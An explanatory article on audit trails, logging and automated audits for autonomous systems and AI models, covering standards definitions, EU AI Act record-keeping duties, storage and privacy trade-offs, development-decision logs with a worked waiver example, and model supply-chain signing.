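# Automated audit tools and digital audit trails for autonomous systems

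## What audit trails and automated audits are for

An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record of what people decided while building a system and what the system did in use. Accountants and computer administrators have kept such trails for decades. Engineers and regulators now want them for autonomous systems, which are vehicles, robots and programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one.

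Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. Investigators will ask which version of the software was running, who approved it, what the robot sensed in the seconds before the collision, and what it did. They can look most of this up if the company kept good records; otherwise they depend on its engineers' memories and whatever the company chooses to hand over.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that in many organisations, the facts needed to investigate a language model are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots. They also drive software agents, which are autonomous systems that act through software tools, for example by running code or sending email. The paper gives the hypothetical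 example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's own reviewers struggle to establish which version gave the advice, what settings it used and who had released it to the public.

### Records, audits and tools

Audit trails and automated audits rely on logs. A log is any machine-written record of events, and NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word that broadly in its draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023). Under this definition, a record still counts as a log if it is incomplete or someone has edited it afterwards.

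NIST's glossary defines an *audit trail* as a record that someone could use to reconstruct and examine the steps that led to an event. Ojewale and colleagues add two requirements. The trail should be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, for instance through a hash chain, in which each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. It should also link technical events to governance events, which are the human decisions behind them, such as an approval, a waiver of a normal control, or a signed statement that the team finished its tests.

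That second demand matters in the robot case. Suppose the log shows that version 4.2 was running at the time of the collision. The trail also holds the approval for that version, signed by a named safety manager and limited to quiet residential streets. Investigators could not learn from either record alone that the robot was working outside its approved area.

The approval belongs to the development record, which covers datasets, tests, code changes and people's decisions about them, and grows at the pace of office work. The operation record covers what the system sensed, decided and did in use, and can grow by many entries a second. Different teams usually keep the two records in different formats, so somebody has to plan how to link them. Ojewale and colleagues link them by tagging every entry with the same identifiers for model, dataset and deployment.

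People carry out audits using records such as audit trails, and the similar names cause confusion. *Audit Trails*, a chapter of NIST's handbook on computer security, describes an audit trail as a series of records and auditing as the review and analysis of an organisation's controls. ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit more strictly, as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets stated criteria. The EU's railway agency reprints this definition in its glossary entry *Audit*. Independence means at least that nobody audits work they are responsible for. ISO's current *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguish between internal audits, audits of a supplier by its customer, and audits by outside certifiers or authorities.

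Compliance evidence is the records an organisation offers to show that it followed a rule. An automated audit tool is software that gathers such evidence, checks it against rules, scans logs for signs of trouble or tests the system itself, with little human work per check. One rule that Ojewale and colleagues suggest for high-risk systems is that no deployment may appear in the audit trail unless an approval covering it appears first. A program can run this simple check thousands of times a day, but it cannot tell from the order of the entries whether the person who approved the deployment had good grounds.

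The main reason to automate audits is the volume of records. NIST's handbook from the 1990s warned that people could almost never review a large system's records in real time, and that whether anyone used the records at all would probably depend on automated tools. One kind of tool it described removed entries of little interest, such as those from nightly backups, which might halve the number left to review. Another flagged a user who normally logged in at 9 a.m. but one day logged in at 4:30 a.m. When a development team runs a tool on its own work, the result is not an audit in ISO's sense, however thorough the tool is, but an independent auditor might use it as evidence.

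### Who needs the records, and for what

Engineers use audit trails day to day to find out why something broke, and above all whether the operator or the system made the mistake. NIST lists making that distinction among the main uses of a trail after a failure. Internal auditors care less about the fault than about the company's conduct. They check whether the required tests took place, whether the right person signed, and whether a temporary waiver quietly became permanent.

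*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, gives the most careful account of transparency for outsiders. The draft defines transparency differently for each group that needs it. The engineering association IEEE has since published the standard as 7001-2021, and IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* recommends that designers also use it during development.

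Regulators and safety certifiers need to see how the manufacturer checked that the system meets its specification and that the specification suits the job. They need at least the specification and a description of the tests. For a more demanding review, they may also need the source code, everything required to repeat the tests and, if the system learns from data, a record of that data's origin and history. How much they should ask for depends on how dangerous the system is. An autopilot for a car deserves far more scrutiny than a program that recommends music.

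Accident investigators need a record of the events before and during the accident and, ideally, of the machine's internal decisions. Winfield and colleagues set out a scale for such records. Near the bottom, the recorder keeps a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs. Higher up, it must also store the robot's high-level decisions, and higher still, the reasons for them. The reasons are hard to record because they are inside the control software, which an outside recorder normally cannot access.

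Lawyers and expert witnesses use all of this evidence and must be able to interpret it for a court or an insurer. They may also want evidence about the company, such as whether it ran a proper quality system or assessed the ethical risks of its product. They need to trust the record too. NIST's handbook suggested that an organisation that expects to use its logs as legal evidence might have to print and sign them every day.

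A trail built for one of these users can fail another. An internal auditor looking for a signature, for example, has little use for the robot's motor commands, which are invaluable to the investigator. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn against saying only that a system complies with their standard, since it could comply by reaching the lowest level for a single group. Recording also has drawbacks. CSIRO's *Audit trail*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, lists slower performance and extra development work, and a delivery robot with cameras also films everyone it passes.

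### What aviation and accounting lend to the idea

The operation record is modeled on the aircraft flight recorder. In 1953 David Warren, a research scientist in Melbourne, thought of a device that would store both instrument readings and cockpit voices, and he built a prototype three years later. Aviation authorities showed little interest at first, but by 1967 the United States required commercial aircraft to carry flight recorders. A modern flight data recorder records dozens of measurements several times a second and typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours.

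In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) argue that every robot should have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical not to have one. It would record the robot's sensor data, its high-level decisions, and the commands it sent to its motors.

The comparison with aviation is a good one, but it makes the robot case look slightly better than it is. An airliner's cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots discussing what they are doing, so investigators get some of their reasoning along with the readings. A delivery robot's recorder will hold only inputs and outputs unless its designers make the software store the reasons for its choices. Aviation also had professional investigators long before it had recorders. The first national agency for air accidents dates from 1915.

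The idea of auditing AI is modeled on financial auditing. A company prepares its accounts under published rules, an outside firm examines them, and investors who have never seen the books rely on the result. Many people have wanted the same for AI, and the fullest early proposal came from Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. The group included researchers from NASA, a reinsurance company and several universities, as well as a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

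Falco and colleagues were impatient with ethical principles because organisations had published dozens of sets, most of them praising transparency, that gave engineers little help in building anything. They proposed independent audits of AI systems whose failure could do serious harm, based on three requirements. Developers would assess the risks before release and say how they had reduced them. The system would keep an audit trail while in use. It would also follow the rules of wherever it operated, which can mean several sets at once. For example, a care robot might fall under a city's privacy rules and the health sector's safety rules.

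The group relied heavily on the history of accounting. They said that generally accepted accounting principles came into force in the United States in 1973, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made listed companies adopt them in under 18 months. In their view, this led to financial reporting that people trust, apart from frauds such as Enron.

The SEC told the public as early as 1938 that it looked to the private sector for accounting principles (SEC, 1976). A new body to write them, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, began in 1973, and the commission then recognised its standards as authoritative (SEC, 2003). The trust that the group admired therefore had at least 35 years of practice behind it before the group's account begins. The analogy still holds as a division of labour, in which a private body writes the rules and a public authority gives them force, but it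 is no reason to expect a working audit system for AI in a year and a half.

### Yes-or-no rules and human judgment

Falco and colleagues also wanted the audit rules to be binary. Experts and affected groups would turn laws, guidelines and good practice into measurable requirements, and a system would either comply with each or not. Binary rules are attractive because they are easy to check and automate, and hard to fudge.

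A financial audit relies on the auditor's judgment as well as many yes-or-no checks. In *AS 1000* (2024), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for audits of US listed companies, requires auditors to exercise professional judgment and scepticism. Auditors give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects". They aim for reasonable assurance, which the board describes as high but not absolute. Some later proposals for AI have moved in this direction. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on outside audits of the leading AI companies, sets out several levels of assurance.

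Binary rules seem best suited to facts that a record can settle, such as whether a recorder was fitted or an approval came before a release. For questions that require judgment, such as whether a robot was safe enough for the street outside a station, engineers usually use a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Falco and colleagues are more cautious about accidents than about audits. They insist that accident investigation is a human process. Investigators take testimony and collect physical evidence, then interpret both alongside the recorder's data to work out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

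*Robot Accident Investigation* describes an invented case in which the robot's recorder and the witnesses each provide only part of the explanation. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her robot fails to call for help. Its recorder shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home, and that its cameras and other sensors were producing bad data. The recorder doesn't show what caused the bad data. Investigators learn that from the cleaner, who wiped the robot down with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex required. Rose remembers nothing after the fall, and the neighbour who found her didn't notice the robot.

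A made-up case can only illustrate a method. The same research programme has since staged accidents with real robots. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which volunteers played the injured wearer, the witnesses and the investigators. This was closer to practice, though everyone involved knew the accident was staged.

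The 2021 proposal by Falco and colleagues would use audit trails both to learn from accidents and to assign blame, and it doesn't fully resolve the conflict between these aims. Air accident investigators work to prevent the next crash, and Winfield and colleagues stress that aviation keeps the investigators' findings separate from any effort to punish or sue, so that people will speak openly. Falco and colleagues look to insurers, courts and government agencies to enforce audits, and each of those has to decide who pays or who was at fault. In one of their examples, a self-driving car crashes because a garage knocked its sensors out of line while mending a flat tyre. An insurer would want a record of everyone who had handled the car, and the garage, knowing this, might prefer to record little. Falco and colleagues do mention a scheme that compensates victims without anyone having to prove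 fault, which would give companies less reason to hide their mistakes.

A good record does not oblige anybody to act on it. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a study of tools for auditing AI, concludes that accountability is far from guaranteed even where audits take place. Ojewale and colleagues also note that an audit trail can establish the order of events, but not that one caused another. For the delivery robot, a sound trail might prove that version 4.2 was running outside its approved area, but not that the software caused the collision or that the robot would have been safe on a quieter street. The question to ask of every recorder, log and automated check is therefore what it can establish, and for whom.

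## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

The best way to choose what a system should record is to list the questions an investigator would ask, then work out which events would answer each one. The team then decides which fields each entry needs, how often to take readings, how long to keep the records and who may read them.

Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary case that shows why the questions should come before the choice of what to record. A health system uses an AI tool called NoteAssist to draft doctors' visit notes and follow-up plans. Months later, its safety staff notice that patients with abnormal test results have been getting late follow-up. They want to know which version of the tool was running and how often doctors accepted its drafts with hardly any edits. Nobody can answer the second question unless the software kept both the draft and the note the doctor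 approved.

### The procedure for one robot

The table below applies the procedure to the delivery robot that broke a pedestrian's wrist. The rates and periods are illustrative, but every period is at least six months, the usual minimum for logs under the EU's AI Act.

| Investigator's question | Events | Fields | Rate | Keep for | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which software was running, and who approved it? | Installation, approval, waiver | Version, approver, reason, approved streets | Every event | 10 years | Safety team, auditors, authorities |
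| Was the robot inside its approved area? | Crossing the boundary | Time, position, map version | Every event, plus position once a second | 1 year | Operations staff, investigators |
| Did it brake in time? | Movement, obstacle detected | Speed, distance to obstacle, brake command | 10 times a second | 6 months | Engineers, investigators |
| What did its sensors pick up? | Collision, hard braking, remote takeover | Video and laser scans, from 20 seconds before to 10 seconds after | Full sensor rate | 6 months, or until any claim ends | Named investigators |
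| Did a person step in? | Remote takeover | Operator, command, time | Every event | 1 year | Operations managers, investigators |

*Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI suggests that agencies log much the same fields as those in the first row: who changed a system, under what authority and why, and the version number.

The question about braking determines the sampling rate in the third row. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, a robot that records its speed once a second travels 1.5 metres between readings, so investigators might not be able to tell whether it started braking before or after it hit her. With ten readings a second, it travels only 15 centimetres between readings.

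That row also includes obstacles, because a log of braking alone would contain nothing about a robot that failed to brake. The European standards body CEN allows for this in its draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, which defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't occur.

A team is unlikely to get the list right the first time. According to CEN's draft international standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The team should therefore revisit its questions after the first complaints and near misses, and after any move to a new kind of street.

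### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets record-keeping duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as screening job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under one of the laws in Annex I. The duties fall on the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and on the deployer, which uses it.

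*Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify dangerous situations or substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The article specifies fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

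Article 11 covers the development record and requires a provider to write technical documentation before selling a system and to keep it up to date (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 11 Technical Documentation*). Annex IV lists the contents, which include test logs, a description of any changes planned in advance, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed (copy published by Better Regulation, 2024). Those signatures are governance events, so the rules already require part of an audit trail, at least formally.

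Under the Act, providers must keep the technical documentation, quality management papers and decisions of outside assessors for 10 years after the system goes on sale, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. Providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* respectively. Both must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

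A rejected job applicant who complains two years later might therefore find that the company still has the signed test reports for its screening program but has deleted the log of her application. Whether the company broke the law would depend on what period was "appropriate to the intended purpose", which the Act doesn't define.

Providers and deployers also have to keep only the logs under their control. A software agent may involve one company that runs the language model, another that builds the agent and a third that uses it, each holding part of the log. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That contract is a sensible place to specify who keeps which log.

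### When the duties start, and for which machines

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. Because standards and national authorities were running late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The same law lets small and medium-sized companies, and those just above that size, use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

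Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit in time can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for software agents, because developers revise them often. A company that relies on it will need good change records to prove that the design has stayed the same.

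These articles mostly don't apply to self-driving cars. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, and the AI Act lists the laws on vehicle type approval in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and those don't include the duties to log, document and retain. The Commission must, however, take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, into account when it writes new vehicle rules. For now, a self-driving car's records come under vehicle law, in particular the UN rules that require a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

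*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the less noticed parts of the new law, explains that machinery, which can include robots, has just moved to Section B too. The Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The articles it must carry over include Article 12 on logging and Article 19 on the provider's logs, but not Article 26 on deployers. If our delivery robot counts as high-risk machinery, its manufacturer should therefore have to keep the logs under its control. It is less clear whether a restaurant chain that runs the robots will have the same duty.

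### What the logging standard adds

Article 12 doesn't specify how often to take a reading, how accurate the clock must be, what format to use or what to do when the memory is full. ISO and IEC are writing a standard, ISO/IEC 24970, that covers these details.

The AI system logging standard reached its final draft in spring 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), and StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still listed it as a final draft in September. The European draft *prEN 18229-1* builds on it and links it to the Act. Once the EU formally recognises the European standard, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements. CEN opened that draft for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, which leaves only six months to redesign a recorder before the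 first duties start.

The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 groups the triggers for a log entry under three headings:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks and users' requests.
- **Automated monitoring:** signs of bias, inputs unlike those the system was built for, and model drift, in which performance changes as conditions do.
- **Human oversight:** people's interventions and checks.

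The company chooses which events to record according to risk and must justify the choice in its technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the accuracy of the timestamps, any limits set by memory or privacy, and what the system does if the log overflows.

The draft standard gives hardly any numbers. Companies must log relevant inputs and outputs at a rate that is technically feasible and lets them manage the risk, which might mean logging more often during a cyberattack. One robot manufacturer could record speed once a second and another ten times a second, and both could comply if they justified their choices. This flexibility is reasonable for a standard that has to cover both chatbots and cranes, but it leaves human auditors to judge each justification.

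The European draft is more specific, requiring logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Such a log would have shown that the robot was working outside its approved streets. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the company to keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. A broken wrist is obvious at once, but bias in a hiring program might become apparent only after years of decisions, and six months of logs would then be far too little.

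### Recording more or less

A team that records everything doesn't have to guess what investigators will ask, but it has to store all that data. A rough calculation shows that the storage needed depends heavily on the type of data.

This example assumes that the robot works 10 hours a day and writes one 200-byte event entry a second. Its four cameras each take 15 frames a second at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 3 bytes per pixel, producing 166 megabytes a second in total. Video compression reduces the camera data by a factor of 50. The laser scanner measures 300,000 points a second at 16 bytes each, which adds 4.8 megabytes a second. Six months is 183 days of work.

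| What the robot keeps | Per day | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Event entries only | 7.2 MB | 1.3 GB |
| All sensor data, uncompressed | 6.1 TB | 1,124 TB |
| All sensor data, with compressed video | 292 GB | 53 TB |
| Compressed 30-second clips of 20 events a day | 4.9 GB | 0.9 TB |

The raw sensor data takes up about 850,000 times as much space as the event entries. Event entries for a whole fleet would fit on a few ordinary disks, but the raw data from a single robot would need a small data centre. Clips are the natural compromise, since six months of them from one robot would fit on a single disk. Their serious weakness is that the robot saves a clip only when something triggers it, so if it brushes past a child without detecting her, it may save nothing. The team can reduce this risk by also saving clips at random times and letting staff request one after a complaint.

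Recording also takes time. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that logs an AI system's policy decisions, tested on one Apple computer. In its faster mode, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds, but a crash could erase the latest records. When it waited for each record to reach permanent storage, it handled only about 240 requests a second, and the typical delay rose to 16 milliseconds. A robot that takes ten speed readings a second could probably use the slower mode, but a busy online service might have to reserve it for the most important records.

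Privacy is a harder problem than storage because cheaper disks don't solve it. The EU's general data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a legitimate purpose, and the AI Act leaves that law in force. The company might want to delete uneventful clips of passers-by after a week, but the ISO/IEC draft lists camera images among what a log can include. Article 12 doesn't settle whether the clips count as logs. If they do, the six-month minimum applies unless data protection law overrides it.

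Companies can keep less personal data without giving up the record entirely. The robot could blur faces before it stores a clip, although investigators might then be unable to tell whether the pedestrian was looking at her phone. Beshane's prototype stores a digital fingerprint of each request instead of the text. The fingerprint can confirm that a copy produced later is genuine, but nobody can rebuild a lost request from it. Beshane warns that fingerprints don't hide information with few possible values. For example, anyone could compute the fingerprint of every house number in a street and see which one matched.

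The Omnibus takes a similar approach to bias testing. Companies may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias if other data isn't sufficient. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, but must keep a record of why they needed it. Later auditors can read the reasons but can't repeat the test on the same data.

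Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict access to a record than to avoid making it. Detailed logs can reveal a system's instructions and the thresholds at which it acts, which competitors would like to see. When the European Commission's AI Office gives companies under investigation access to its case files, EU rules protect business secrets, but the office can still disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

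Companies worry more about liability than about storage costs, since a log that explains an accident can also prove that the company was at fault. The AI Office can order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance for the systems it supervises. It can also fine a company that gives it incomplete information.

Keeping as little as the law allows can weaken a company's defense. The AI Office has five years after an infringement ends to impose a fine, so a company that deletes its logs after six months could face an accusation in the fourth year with nothing to show that its system had worked properly.

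Companies should therefore set their deletion schedule before anything goes wrong, and suspend it for the relevant records as soon as someone reports an accident. It is routine for the robot's owner to delete the clip on schedule when nobody has complained, but if the owner deletes it the day after the pedestrian's lawyer writes, a court may well infer that the clip would have hurt the owner's case.

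## Logging development decisions

The development record should let an outsider work out how a particular version of a system came into use and who accepted its known faults. Ojewale and colleagues give one of the fullest accounts of what this record should contain. They wrote their list for language models, but most of it also applies to a robot's perception model, the software that detects pedestrians and obstacles in camera images.

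### What to record at each stage

The framework covers the technical facts about a model, and the decisions people made about them, from its first training to daily use.

| Stage | Technical facts | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first general training on a large body of data | Sources, licences and filtering of the data; training settings; test results | Approval to start; exceptions for particular data sources; terms of release |
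| Model selection | Exact name and version; where the team got it; licence | Who is responsible; intended and excluded uses |
| Adaptation to a task | Dataset versions; instructions and safety settings; origin of any human feedback | Approval to use the data |
| Release | Test results and what the tests covered | Who authorised release, for what use, on what conditions |
| Deployment | Version, place and time; settings in force | Decision to go live; who may change or withdraw the system |
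| Monitoring | Usage; repeated checks; signs of drift; incidents | Who handled each incident, what they decided and on what evidence |

Few companies go through every stage of development themselves. A company that downloads a finished model starts at model selection. Ojewale and colleagues treat this choice as a serious commitment because the company takes on the model's limitations and licence terms. The company should record which of the supplier's documents it relied on, since the supplier may later change them.

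Teams can also change a system's behaviour without retraining it. For example, an engineer might raise the confidence a robot needs before it treats a shape as a person, which could matter more than a month of new training. These settings therefore need version numbers and named authors too. Each update should have a documented reason, new test results and an approval that links it to the version it replaces.

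### How the entries get into the log

Busy engineers forget to fill in forms, so software should write most of the log entries. In the framework's capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters plug into the tools a team already uses. When a training run ends or a release script installs a new version, an emitter writes an entry.

An emitter can't detect a manager's decision, so the capture layer also includes checkpoints where people enter governance events. These include approvals of datasets or releases, risk waivers limited by time or scope, and attestations, which are signed statements, such as confirmation that the company holds a licence for its data. Each entry records who made the decision, the reason, the versions it covers, any limits and the supporting documents.

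Ojewale and colleagues record each of these decisions as a separate event in the same log as the technical entries, so that a program can search them. A safety manager could search the log every Monday for waivers that expire that week.

The store layer adds each entry to the end of the log and uses a hash chain to expose later changes. All entries share twelve fields: an event number, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the event type, the model ID, the dataset ID, the deployment ID, free-form details, the entry's hash, the previous entry's hash, and an optional signature. Industries can add their own required fields.

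Auditors work in the use layer. They can check the chain, list everything that happened to one model in order, compare two releases, or export part of the log for an investigation. The system can also log those exports, which leaves a record of who looked at what.

Ojewale and colleagues also published a small open-source Python prototype. Developers can attach it to Hugging Face's model-training software with a few lines of code. The prototype then writes a log entry when training starts and ends, after each pass through the data, and whenever the software tests or saves the model. A separate command prompts a manager for the details of an approval, waiver or attestation and adds them to the same log.

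The paper describes the extra load on a system as modest but gives no measurements. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, built a similar library and found that recording took about 22 millionths of a second per event and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. The computing load is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from using such a tool. The time people spend writing down their reasons is probably a much larger burden, but neither paper measured that time or tested its software in a working organisation. Ojewale and colleagues use their invented bank and hospital cases to explain how a trail would have helped, which makes the benefit plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

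### What model cards and experiment trackers leave out

Most AI teams already keep some records, and many publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, test results and limitations at one point in time. A card might list poor performance after dark as a limitation of a perception model, but it doesn't show who released the model despite this, or whether somebody changed the settings a week later.

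Experiment trackers such as MLflow save the settings and scores of every training run, and version control systems such as Git save every change to the code with its author and a message. Both capture far more technical detail than a model card. However, they were designed for developers, who mostly want to repeat a result or undo a mistake. A tracker can show that the team released run 57 instead of run 61, but it will rarely show that run 61 missed fewer pedestrians and that a product manager chose run 57 because it was faster.

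A disciplined team could use these tools to build most of an audit trail by requiring an approval for every code change and linking it to a test report. Without shared identifiers, though, an investigator might have to match entries from three tools that each use a different name for the same model.

### An example: a waiver for daylight only

The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* lists accident investigation as one use of development logs for the perception systems of self-driving vehicles. The eight invented records below show what such a log might contain for P31, a new perception model for a company's delivery robots. The company allows a new model to miss at most 0.5% of pedestrians in tests, both by day and after dark.

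| No. | When | Event | Who | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 10:15 | Dataset registered | Data engineer | D14: 60,000 winter images from the company's own robots |
| 2 | 4 March, 02:40 | Training finished | Training script | P31, trained on D14; code version, settings, file fingerprint |
| 3 | 5 March, 16:20 | Evaluation | Test script | P31 missed 0.3% of pedestrians by day and 1.2% after dark |
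| 4 | 6 March, 15:30 | Risk waiver | Safety manager | P31 may run despite the night result: Northside, 08:00–17:00, until 20 March. Reason: the old model mistakes snowbanks for people and stops in the road |
| 5 | 6 March, 15:45 | Approval | Safety manager | P31 may go into use within the limits of record 4 |
| 6 | 9 March, 07:30 | Deployment | Release script, for a fleet engineer | P31 on 12 robots: Northside, 08:00–17:00 |
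| 7 | 13 March, 10:50 | Deployment | Release script, for a dispatcher | P31 on 8 robots: Northside, 11:00–21:00 |
| 8 | 20 March, 17:05 | Deployment ended | Release script, for a fleet engineer | P31 removed from the 12 robots in record 6 |

An auditor can now search for deployments that exceed the waiver, using a query like this:

```sql
SELECT d.event_id
FROM   deployments d
JOIN   waivers w ON w.model_id = d.model_id
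WHERE  d.area  <> w.area
   OR  d.opens  < w.opens
   OR  d.closes > w.closes
   OR  COALESCE(d.ended, CURRENT_DATE) > w.expires;
```

The query matches each deployment to the waiver for the same model and compares the area, the hours and the end date. The last line treats a deployment that nobody has ended as still running today. The query returns record 7 because those eight robots were due to work until 21:00, four hours past the limit. From 21 March it would also return record 7 because nobody had removed P31 from the robots when the waiver expired.

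A simpler check that only looked for an approval before every deployment would have missed the problem, because the safety manager approved P31 a week before the dispatcher installed it. The query works only because record 4 has separate fields for the hours and the area. The prototype stores limits like these as free text, so a manager could type "daytime only" and a program would have no values to compare. A company that uses waivers should make those fields compulsory and have the release script run the query before it installs anything. The development record also can't establish that the eight robots drove after dark, so investigators need the robots' own logs for that.

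### Passing records between companies

The robot company may have bought its original perception model from a supplier that considers its training data a trade secret. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier publish a signed pointer, which is a reference to one entry in its private log with a few harmless details such as the model's version and fingerprint. The robot company stores the pointer in its own trail. If an accident happens, an auditor can use the pointer to confirm that both companies are referring to the same model, without seeing the training data, and to identify which log entry to request. The pointer is useless if the supplier has deleted its log.

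Bills of materials are a more established way to pass information along. A software bill of materials lists a program's components with their versions and licences, so a company that hears of a flaw in one component can look up which of its robots contain it. An AI bill of materials adds details such as models, datasets and their known limitations.

Those details are often missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a tool from the software security group OWASP on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool built a bill of materials for each model from its public documentation and scored it for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was under 69. Only 39% of the bills named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% included a safety assessment. Nearly all had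 a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

These figures measure what the tool could find, not how many companies issue bills of materials. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. This looks more like a flaw in the tool than a true absence of such statements, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may have affected the results. The placeholder descriptions are the more useful warning, because an auditor who only checked that the description field was filled in would have passed almost every model.

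Signed model files let a buyer detect whether somebody swapped or altered a model on its way to the robot. The publisher computes a fingerprint of each file and signs the list, and the buyer recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the list. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), users still have to check the signatures manually at download. Red Hat ships an add-on that checks signatures automatically, but only for programs that the operator has labelled. Publishers also have to sign a model again after every change, which *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes as impractically slow for the largest models with current methods.

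People who run models on their own machines often use quantized copies, which store each number less precisely to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature on the original model doesn't verify the copy, which usually comes from a different publisher. That publisher can sign the copy, but this only proves who published it, and a dishonest publisher can sign a sabotaged copy.

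A buyer could repeat the compression and compare the results, but only with a record of how the publisher did it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded the full software environment that produced the files, and the file format has no field for it. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the files in four collections from the published information and failed every time. Once they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files they tested matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. Publishers could therefore close the gap with little effort by signing a list of everything that went into each copy.

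### Reasons written for the file

The safety manager in the example gave her reason for the waiver before any robot used the new model. She could have left the field blank and filled it in after an accident, when she knew what she would have to justify. She could also have written it with a court case in mind. Nakrani acknowledges that the software relies on honest entries and doesn't check whether they are true.

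An audit trail handles reasons given after the fact fairly well. If the release script installs a model only when its approval is complete, someone has to record the reason for the decision before anyone knows how the deployment will turn out. Anyone who explains the decision later can add a new entry with its own date, and investigators can weigh it as hindsight.

Reasons written for lawyers are harder to deal with, because an entry like "risk assessed and accepted" can be prompt and properly signed but still useless. The best remedy is to require claims that somebody else can check. An auditor could count how often the old model stopped for snowbanks that winter. The link to record 3 also makes it hard for the manager to later deny knowing about the night result. But managers who worry about liability may stay vague whatever the form asks for. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments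 on whether people behave differently when they know an audit is possible. Until somebody runs them, we won't know whether audit trails improve decisions or only make the wording more careful.

### When AI agents write the code

An audit trail links each change to a person, but software agents now write much of the code that people submit. Investigators may also want to know which changes came from an agent. If one AI model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake, engineers can use a list of its changes to see where to look.

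Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found only 118 with a policy on AI contributions. They counted 60 policies that require contributors to disclose AI use and 88 that require a person to take part. The count of 60 may be too high, since it includes the Electron project's policy, which only encourages disclosure. Many policies apply to "significant" or "meaningful" use of AI without defining either word.

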